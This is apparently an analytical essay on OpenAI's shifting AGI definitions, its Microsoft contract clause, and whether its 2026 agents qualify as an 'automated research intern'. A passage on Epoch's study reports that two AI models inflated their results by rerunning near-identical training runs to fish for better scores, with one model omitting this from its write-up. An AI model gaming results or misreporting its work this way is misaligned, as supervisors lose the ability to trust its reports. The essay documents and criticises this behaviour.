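In late September the German newspaper Die Welt asked Altman in Berlin when AI would be smarter than people in every respect. He thought GPT-5 was already smarter than he was in many ways, though it still failed at things people find easy. He wouldn't name a year, but he said he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do".

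Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quotes Altman accurately in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, but the headline overstates what he said. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero could do something no person could, and nobody thought it had surpassed human intelligence. Altman's "very surprised" presumably means he gave failure a chance of less than about 10 per cent, so he was very confident, but the event he predicted was loosely defined.

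He was bolder about superintelligence. He said that in "another couple of years" it would become very plausible for AI to make scientific discoveries that people could not make on their own, and that this would "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence". Counting from his remarks in Berlin, that means about September 2027. A year earlier, he had written that superintelligence was possibly a few thousand days away, which means 2030 at the earliest.

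He had lowered the standard for superintelligence, though he may also have come to expect faster progress. In 2023 he and his co-founders had described superintelligence as dramatically more capable than AGI. A system that makes one discovery that humans could not might still be unable to run a small shop, and might not even be AGI.

He also said he would be surprised if progress in 2026 was slower than in 2024 and 2025, and he expected that the models of late 2026 would have surprised people in September 2025. He could "easily imagine" AI doing 30 to 40 per cent of the economy's tasks "in the not very distant future", a timeframe too vague to test any time soon.

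### What happened next

Evidence from the following year weakened the argument that progress had stalled. In November 2025 METR measured a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, only slightly longer than GPT-5's, with a margin of error from 75 to 350 minutes. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, found that the best models had improved almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the previous two. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list and warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level, they would not have reached 16 hours until about March 2027. AI systems also solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, well within the two years Altman had allowed on CNBC. In September Brockman called GPT-6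 Astra the start of the AGI era.

Marcus and others had treated GPT-5 as a sign that progress was running out, but progress continued. This does not show that Marcus was wrong about what AGI needs, since the new systems relied heavily on reasoning and tools as well as scale.

They were more accurate about OpenAI's own pretraining. In August 2026 Altman told Time that the company had made missteps, and that "specifically on pretraining in research, we fell behind where we wanted to be", according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox*. By then Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in annualised revenue and private valuation. Altman's admission is consistent with Epoch's account of 2025, in which OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. It conflicts with the idea that pretraining had reached its limit, because OpenAI would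 then have lost little by falling behind.

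## 2019 to spring 2026: how the definition of AGI changed in contracts and in speech

In August 2025, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", but billions of dollars still depended on its definition. Since 2019, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had given Microsoft rights only to technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI also used the term in its mission, its forecasts and, by 2026, an executive's job title, and a definition that suits one of these uses can be useless for another.

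### What a declaration was worth

In 2019 OpenAI needed a great deal of money for computers but didn't want to sell an investor the technology that its mission reserved for everyone. Its solution was to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", according to a July 2019 post quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Microsoft could sell products based on those technologies, but the licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's non-profit board had the right to decide when the company had built it.

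The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page document defines AGI in almost exactly the Charter's words. Leaving "most" undefined is acceptable in a statement of principles but risky in a contract, because the two companies could disagree in court about what it means.

If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2025, Microsoft, which had by then invested more than $13 billion in the company, would have had no right to the new system or anything OpenAI built after it. Microsoft products that ran on OpenAI's models, such as Copilot and Bing, would have started to fall behind. Microsoft couldn't have built a replacement, because the agreement barred it from pursuing its own AGI until 2030, according to The Decoder.

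OpenAI therefore had an obvious reason to declare AGI as early as possible, and Microsoft had one to make that difficult, as *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The threat alone gave OpenAI leverage. Actually declaring AGI would have been risky, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's data centres and needed its consent to restructure, and Microsoft would probably have sued.

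While OpenAI and Microsoft were renegotiating in 2025, each company's leaders held beliefs about AGI that suited their company. Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, according to people whose accounts OODA Loop summarised. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, and Microsoft wanted to remove the clause.

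In February 2025 Nadella dismissed AI companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*. He still had a good argument, because a company that can get out of a contract by reaching AGI shouldn't be the one to decide whether it has. Nadella preferred to look at economic growth, which was only about 2 per cent a year in developed countries. But growth responds very slowly to new technology. Companies took decades to reorganise their factories around electric motors, and a machine could meet the Charter's definition years before it affected growth.

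### Five levels and $100 billion

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a scale with five levels. The first level was chatbots that can hold a conversation. The second was "reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. The third was agents that can act for a user for several days, the fourth was "innovators" that help to invent things, and the fifth was systems that could do the work of a whole organisation. Executives said that OpenAI was at the first level and close to the second, which Altman later said it had reached with o1.

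None of the levels was labelled AGI. The scale replaced one yes-or-no question with five smaller ones, which made the company's progress easier to describe. But it also implied that the abilities would arrive in order, and they didn't. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, a fourth-level ability, while agents were only beginning to manage the several days of independent work required for the third level.

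In December 2024, The Information reported a very different definition, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to meet the older requirement of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work.

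The number makes sense as protection for an investor. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its early investments, about seven times the $13 billion it had put in. With the profit condition in the contract, OpenAI couldn't cut Microsoft off until OpenAI's technology could earn roughly that much.

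The $100 billion profit test is a poor measure of intelligence. If three companies built equally good AGI and competed on price, perhaps none of them would make that much. A company with a popular but limited chatbot might make it in twenty years. The words "ability to generate" help a little, because OpenAI would not have had to earn the money first. But someone would have to forecast the profits of a new technology, which is no easier than deciding whether it counts as AGI.

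OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. If the contract's profit condition is read strictly, as requiring profits already earned, Altman's forecast of AGI by January 2029 could come true under the Charter's definition years before Microsoft had to accept that AGI existed.

### An expert panel, then no clause

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI needed it more urgently, because it stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it didn't complete its restructuring by the end of the year. Microsoft approved the restructuring and received a stake of about 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim.

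OpenAI (2025) listed what would depend on the panel:

| Microsoft's right | Until verification | After verification |
|---|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Yes | Yes, through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and exclusive sale of access to its models through Azure | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's confidential research methods | Yes, but only through 2030 | No |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Yes | No |

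The change in the first row was Microsoft's main gain, because a declaration of AGI could no longer leave Copilot with an ageing model. After AGI, Microsoft could run OpenAI's newest products, but it would lose access to the secret methods behind them and to models that OpenAI kept for internal use. Microsoft was also now free to pursue AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, it had to stay within limits on computing power, which the companies set well above what the leading models of the day needed.

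Microsoft's shares in OpenAI also reduced the conflict over revenue. If verification saved OpenAI a dollar in payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's loss would be closer to 73 cents, because it owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI.

The companies did not name the panel's members or publish the test the panel would apply. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it had not changed, but they again did not give the definition (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the $100 billion condition still applied.

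The companies issued that statement on 27 February, the day Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes had reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the money might depend on a stock market listing or on AGI. The filings that GeekWire examined partly confirm this. Amazon committed $15 billion at once and must pay the other $35 billion if OpenAI goes public or a certain milestone is met, but the filings redact the milestone.

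That morning, CNBC's interviewer asked Altman whether OpenAI's new deals had AGI limits like Microsoft's. According to CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026), he replied that AGI now seemed "like a near term thing" and that OpenAI wasn't making new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached". This is weak evidence for GeekWire's reading that Amazon's milestone was not AGI, because a deal under which Amazon pays another $35 billion at AGI doesn't stop at AGI. If the milestone is AGI, OpenAI has a strong financial incentive to meet the contract's definition of it before Amazon's commitment expires at the end of 2028.

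Altman's answer also shows how his timeline affected business. A partner loses little from a clause that ends its rights at AGI if AGI is thirty years away, but it is unlikely to invest $50 billion on those terms if both sides think AGI may come in two. His refusal to make such deals is therefore some evidence that he meant "near term", though investors would have objected to the clause even if only they expected AGI soon.

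The Microsoft clause lasted two more months. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would continue paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the clause was dead. In September, Brockman confirmed that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes.

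OpenAI had given up its chance to end the payments early by declaring AGI. In return it got a cap on the total and the freedom to sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive.

### "AGI kinda went whooshing by"

Altman began complaining about the term "AGI" while the clause was in force. He called it "sloppy" and "weakly defined" in early 2025. That October, when the companies announced the panel, he called it "hugely overloaded", according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. He and Pachocki preferred to talk about the automated AI researcher they wanted by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" rather than try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI", The Decoder reported. "Automated AI researcher" is a narrower term than "AGI", but it has the same weakness if OpenAI decides at the end what would count.

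In December 2025 Altman went further. In an interview that Windows Central quotes, he proposed agreeing that "AGI kinda went whooshing by". He said it hadn't changed the world much, though it would in the long term, "but okay, fine, we built AGIs". He described a "fuzzy period" in which some people thought AGI existed and more were coming to think so.

Thirteen months earlier, Altman had expected AGI to have "whooshed by" within five years, so anyone who accepts his proposal can say that forecast came true early. But he was proposing how to use the term "AGI". In the quoted remarks, he didn't report a new result that had changed his mind or say that OpenAI had found what he thought GPT-5 was missing.

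He regretted that nobody had defined AGI properly and wanted to avoid the same mistake with superintelligence. He suggested defining it as a system that could do a better job than any person could, "even with the assistance of AI", as President of the United States, head of a major company or the scientist in charge of a very large laboratory.

Those last words make the test much harder. A system might beat every unaided chief executive and still lose to a good one who uses it as an adviser, because the executive catches some of its mistakes. The system passes only when the executive can add nothing. Chess has gone through both stages. For some years a strong player with a computer could beat the computer alone, but today the player mostly makes the computer's play worse.

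This standard is also stricter than the one Altman had used in Berlin three months before, when he said that discoveries beyond human reach would start to feel like superintelligence. The stricter standard would be hard to apply, because nobody can run the same presidency twice, once with a person and once with a machine, and people disagree about what makes a good president. The laboratory is the most practical of his three examples, since someone could at least compare the results of two laboratories with equal budgets.

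Altman soon changed his position again, saying in a Forbes profile published early in 2026 that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". According to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he told the magazine a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but probably not a big one. Nadella responded, "I don't think we are anywhere close to AGI", as quoted in *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress*.

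The correction is more informative about Altman's timeline than the original remark. If AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs, OpenAI had known less about how to build it than he claimed in January 2025, and even medium-sized breakthroughs are hard to schedule. On CNBC in February, he wouldn't give a date and said that people now defined AGI in different ways, but he also said that progress was perhaps faster than even he had expected.

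Meanwhile, OpenAI was also using the term in team names and job titles. Until October 2024, a team called AGI Readiness advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. In May 2025, OpenAI hired Fidji Simo as CEO of Applications to run its products and business operations, Kahn (2025) reported. By April 2026 she was head of AGI deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). A company can deploy only what it has, so the new title suggests either that AGI already existed or that OpenAI was willing to use the name for ChatGPT and its other products, though it is not evidence of what those products could do.

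### GPT-6 Astra under the Charter's definition

Applying the Charter's definition to a particular model can show how much the definition's vagueness matters. GPT-6 Astra is the obvious choice, because Brockman said at its launch in September 2026 that he personally thought AGI had arrived.

This calculation counts all paid work in the United States, measured by wages. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37 per cent of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46 per cent of all wages. They are roughly the jobs that a system working through a computer could do. If Astra outperformed people at all of them, it would still fall just short of "most" paid work.

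Other jobs also include some computer work, such as a nurse's record-keeping or a builder's estimates. If a tenth of the wages in those jobs pays for such tasks, computer work's share of wages rises by 5.4 percentage points to 51.4 per cent. Astra could then qualify only if it outperformed people at about 97 per cent of all computer work. If the definition excludes physical work, Astra needs to outperform people at only a little over half of computer work. The Charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts, so whether Astra qualifies can depend on how the definition is read.

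The evidence about Astra's performance is also incomplete. OpenAI said the model could automate tasks including circuit-board design, tax returns, financial modelling and engineering design, according to Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026). These tasks are economically valuable, but a program can complete a tax return without doing it better than an accountant. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. That is good evidence that Astra can adapt to new situations, which a highly autonomous system must do, but it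 doesn't show that Astra outperforms humans at economically valuable work.

An older result may be more relevant. GPT-5 matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases on OpenAI's internal test of office work. Astra is more than a year newer, so it very likely beats them at more than half of such tasks. But a job also involves deciding which tasks need doing, dealing with colleagues and noticing when something has gone wrong.

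Astra almost certainly isn't AGI if all paid work counts, but it may be if only computer work counts, though OpenAI hasn't published the evidence that would show it. In October 2025, Fortune described OpenAI's definition as a system that performs most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as a human or better. That version leaves out physical work, accepts performance equal to a human's, and measures tasks instead of whole jobs. These small changes in wording make the test much easier, and Astra probably passes it.

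### Uneven abilities or useful vagueness

Altman says he gave up on the word "AGI" because it no longer refers to anything definite, and the Astra example supports him. The term is useful if a machine's abilities all reach human level at about the same time, because every reasonable definition then gives nearly the same date. That hasn't happened, so the dates under different definitions may be many years apart. Brockman said the founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise, so they may well have been surprised.

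A less flattering explanation is that vagueness suited OpenAI. As long as the company alone could declare AGI, a loose definition strengthened its position against Microsoft. Altman clearly had the contract in mind when he spoke in public, because a footnote in his February 2025 essay says he was not reinterpreting the contract's definition. A vague term also allows a chief executive to tell a magazine that AGI is basically here and withdraw the claim a few days later with few consequences.

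But the contracts became more precise. The companies started with the Charter's wording, then added a sum of money, then a panel of outside experts. OpenAI never made the declaration that the vagueness was supposed to make easy. If the clause had been the main reason its leaders spoke loosely, they should have become clearer after April 2026, when the clause was gone. They didn't, and in September Brockman was still calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

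Publicity explains OpenAI's continued use of the term "AGI" better than the contract does. OpenAI could have dropped the word if it thought it useless. Instead, it put the word in an executive's title and then in the launch of its next big model, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Because progress is uneven, nobody can say exactly when AGI arrives, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI kept announcing it.

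## October 2025 to September 2026: the dated goals for automating AI research

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an expert panel would verify any claim of AGI. In a livestream the same day, Altman and Pachocki set two goals that didn't depend on the term "AGI". Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

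Altman thought such goals were easier to define than AGI. They also bear more directly on how soon superintelligence might arrive, because a machine that does AI research would speed up AI development. A machine that counts as AGI because it does tax returns and legal research wouldn't necessarily do so. OpenAI's superalignment team had already planned in 2023 to build an automated researcher for safety work.

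According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Pachocki said that by "AI researcher" he meant a machine, "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted the AI intern to speed up human researchers significantly and the AI researcher to run its own projects.

Altman hedged the dates more than the coverage suggests. He used the word "plausible", which can describe something with a 30 per cent chance, and wrote on X that OpenAI might "totally fail". Yet the title of Bellan (2025), *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, reads as a firm promise, and The Information wrote of a "very specific prediction". OpenAI had a reason to sound confident. It completed its restructuring that day, which made raising capital easier, and it was planning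 $1.4 trillion of computing. But missing a public date could also embarrass the company, and the first was only eleven months away.

On the livestream Pachocki also said it was possible that deep learning was less than a decade away from superintelligence. That would mean by October 2035, about a month after the latest date in the table of Altman's "few thousand days". Pachocki's statement doesn't commit him to a fast takeoff, because it would still hold if OpenAI built its automated researcher on time in March 2028 and superintelligence arrived seven years later.

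### "Very small discoveries"

Nine days after the livestream, OpenAI described the same path in terms of what AI would be able to discover. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond", but said it could be wrong.

OpenAI also wrote that its systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%", because they could beat the best people in some very hard intellectual competitions. Competitions are a poor guide to research ability, since somebody else has chosen the problem and knows it has an answer. The length of the tasks AI could do was better evidence. In software engineering, AI had gone from tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take more than an hour, and OpenAI expected it to do tasks that take days or weeks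 "soon".

It also estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling 40-fold a year. In February Altman had estimated a tenfold annual fall. After two years, a fixed budget for automated research would pay for 1,600 times as many copies of the same agent at the 40-fold rate, and 100 times as many at the tenfold rate.

The forecast for 2026 was far too cautious. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians hadn't known whether a smooth flow could "blow up" and reach infinite speed. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout,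 they worked a total of 880,000 hours, equal to about 440 years of full-time work for one person.

The forecast was strictly correct, since a system that can solve Navier–Stokes can also make small discoveries. But OpenAI had not expected significant ones until 2028.

The proof is harder to interpret as evidence about automated research, partly because people disagree about who deserves credit for it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people found the promising approach and the agents did a huge amount of well-directed work, which is closer to an intern's job than a researcher's. Mathematics also suits agents unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof, while nothing similar can check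 whether an AI experiment was worth running.

### What OpenAI measured

Two days before publishing the proof, OpenAI had announced that, "according to our measurements", it had its research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses "intern" to mean a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The company also reported "strong progress" toward the March 2028 goal. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind*, published the same day, also discussed recursive self-improvement (RSI), which the programmer Willison (2026) suspected was OpenAI's "new AGI".

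Many of the figures in the September post measure how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labour. A researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours reaches that figure. Until June, total agent time had been less than total human time.

Kahn described this as more than three days of "research output" for every human day, but the figure measures the agents' running time. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out, OpenAI had not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the science. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. The figure could also understate output, because an agent that does a day's work in an hour adds only an eighth of a workday.

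The median person in OpenAI's research organisation, which includes managers and people who build infrastructure, used more than $600 of agent time a day, and the person at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI calculated these sums from the prices it charges customers, so its own costs were probably lower. The gap suggests that a few people had reorganised their work around agents while most had not. By October the median had reached $2,400 a day.

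The number of experiments per researcher was also higher than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Agents presumably helped, but OpenAI acknowledged that its supply of compute had also grown a lot, which could let researchers run more experiments even without agents.

Researchers were asking one another for help less often, which is better evidence that the agents were useful. They posted less in one of the main technical support channels, fewer people came to several teams' troubleshooting sessions, and one team stopped holding its sessions. People usually stop asking colleagues because they have found answers elsewhere.

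OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which has six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, but high-level planning was still "a minimal fraction" of the output. Counting output probably understates planning, since a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence and a data pipeline takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also wrote that people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

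The success rates are the most relevant figures because the definition of an intern concerns finishing tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

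OpenAI gave newer figures in a November report, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) covered. These are the estimated shares of delegated tasks that agents completed with no human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
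| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate varied just as much with the kind of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

### Did OpenAI have its intern?

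OpenAI wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result. The definition includes tasks that take a few days, but the table only gives rates for tasks of up to eight hours, or one working day.

METR's curve for success and task length gives a rough idea of how agents would do on longer tasks. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours stand for the two bands, the October figures imply a time horizon of about 2.2 hours and a β, the steepness of the curve, of about 0.66. For a task of three working days, or 24 hours, the result is

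p = 1 / (1 + (24/2.2)<sup>0.66</sup>) ≈ 0.17

By this estimate, an agent working alone in October would have finished about one in six three-day tasks. The estimate extends a curve a long way from only two points, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

However, the definition doesn't require agents to work alone, and needing correction twice in three days wouldn't disqualify a human intern. Agents succeed much more often with help. In March they completed 13 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. If more than half of all successes that month needed help, the total success rate was above 26 per cent.

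Whether agents "can" carry out such tasks is also a matter of degree, because the definition sets no minimum success rate. An agent that succeeds at a task once in six attempts can do it in one sense, but most people would expect an intern to be more reliable.

The success rates are also hard to interpret for two reasons. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate and presumably pick ones they expect an agent to manage, which would make the rates higher than they would be for research tasks in general. OpenAI also left out of the September figures any tasks whose outcome the classifier labelled uncertain. If 30 tasks out of 100 succeed, 20 fail and 50 are uncertain, the published rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent.

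OpenAI had also changed its standard since October 2025, when it wanted an intern that would significantly speed up its researchers. Its September 2026 definition covers what the system can do but not how much it speeds up research. OpenAI reported a "broader impression" among its staff that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but warned that overall progress would probably lag behind the measures in the post. Such impressions of speed can be wrong, as in METR's experiment with early-2025 tools, where programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

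OpenAI was more reserved in its safety assessments that summer. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rated none of the three GPT-5.6 models "High" for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches that level if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. An intern is less than that, so the two positions are compatible. But "automated research intern" probably meant something less than a good junior colleague for everyone at OpenAI.

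### Outside tests

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), researchers outside OpenAI, tested whether agents could do research that nobody had broken into well-defined tasks. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in what they call a shadow evaluation. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it has been relying on.

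For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 in model credit, and graphics processors for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents did the engineering well, fixing crashed machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors instead.

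The agents showed poor judgement. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents rejected ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, then presented the negative results as findings. In about fifteen rounds of self-review, the AI reviewers they used never recommended acceptance. The reviews contained many of the objections the human graders later raised, but the agents added caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

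Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The study covers only two papers, and the graders may have been biased because they knew a machine had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But the scores were so low that a little bias would hardly change the outcome.

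This is strong evidence that the models of mid-2026 were not automated researchers, though OpenAI hadn't claimed they were. It is much weaker evidence that they were not automated research interns. An agent that does all the engineering but chooses bad experiments roughly fits the definition of an intern, provided that a person chooses the experiments instead.

In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described a test by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of training a language model after pretraining. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

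On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15 per cent, apparently by reusing older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the better scores. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The best of ten runs will typically score about 53, which looks like progress. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol did not mention them in its own.

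This is a problem for an intern as much as for a researcher, because a supervisor who must recheck everything saves less time. OpenAI had a similar problem in October, when it released mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

After the main test in Epoch's study, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and its score still fell short of the original. Of the study's results, this one bears most directly on the intern, because reproducing a published method is clearly a well-defined research task. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, seems to have memorised SDPO in training. It scored higher than the other models by reimplementing part of the method, but it didn't match the original either.

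Neither result is a clean test of OpenAI's claim, because Fable 5 is a competitor's model, Astra was told to invent a method rather than copy one, and both worked without the human direction that OpenAI's definition assumes. But the results suggest that execution remained a weakness, even when a model already had the idea.

Other evidence is more favourable to OpenAI. In July, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, which would make the job much longer than "a few days". Kirgis and colleagues noted that the 81-page system card for the models didn't mention it, so outsiders have little detail to check. A single success also doesn't show how often agents succeed at such tasks.

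Epoch's staff also tried newer models on their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 65 per cent on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. In an earlier trial, AI had failed every task that one Epoch researcher took from his job. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

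OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. People who build a product may overrate it, but they probably wouldn't give up that much of their team for a tool that didn't help.

OpenAI probably had something that could be called an intern by September 2026, if an intern can need frequent help and often fail. Its published figures support this for tasks that take up to a day. OpenAI's own definition also included tasks that take several days, but the only evidence for those is a few examples and the company's own claims.

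### From intern to researcher

An intern's supervisor chooses the question, notices when the work is going wrong and decides when it is finished. An automated researcher would have to do most of this itself. Kahn described it as a system that could set its own research questions. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described it as one that could handle a project from start to finish.

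Supervision matters more on longer projects because errors accumulate. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. It will finish the project without a mistake only 12 per cent of the time. If a supervisor catches and fixes nine mistakes out of ten, each step comes out right 99 per cent of the time and the project succeeds 82 per cent of the time.

The shadow evaluations suggest that adding an AI supervisor isn't enough. The AI reviewers found serious faults, but the agents still couldn't work out which ones were fatal or when to start again. Reinforcement learning may teach these skills slowly, because nobody can tell whether a decision made in the first week was right until the system finishes a long project. But if AI reviewers can eventually score research reliably, laboratories could train agents against those scores, and progress might be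 quick. Kirgis and colleagues raised this possibility but couldn't tell whether their reviewers were discerning or rejected everything, since both papers were bad.

There were signs of change by November. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement, according to The Rundown AI, and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents. The claim about Codex is only a hint of change, because "helped to generate" could mean anything from proposing an idea to running the test that suggested it.

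### What would count by March 2028

The target for 2028 is looser than it first appeared. Coverage of the livestream described a "fully automated" or "fully autonomous" researcher, but in September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it wanted one that "can work under human supervision". Supervision might mean approving every experiment or reading a finished paper once a month. Unless OpenAI defines how much supervision it means before the deadline, it will be able to declare success with a system that many people would still consider intern-level.

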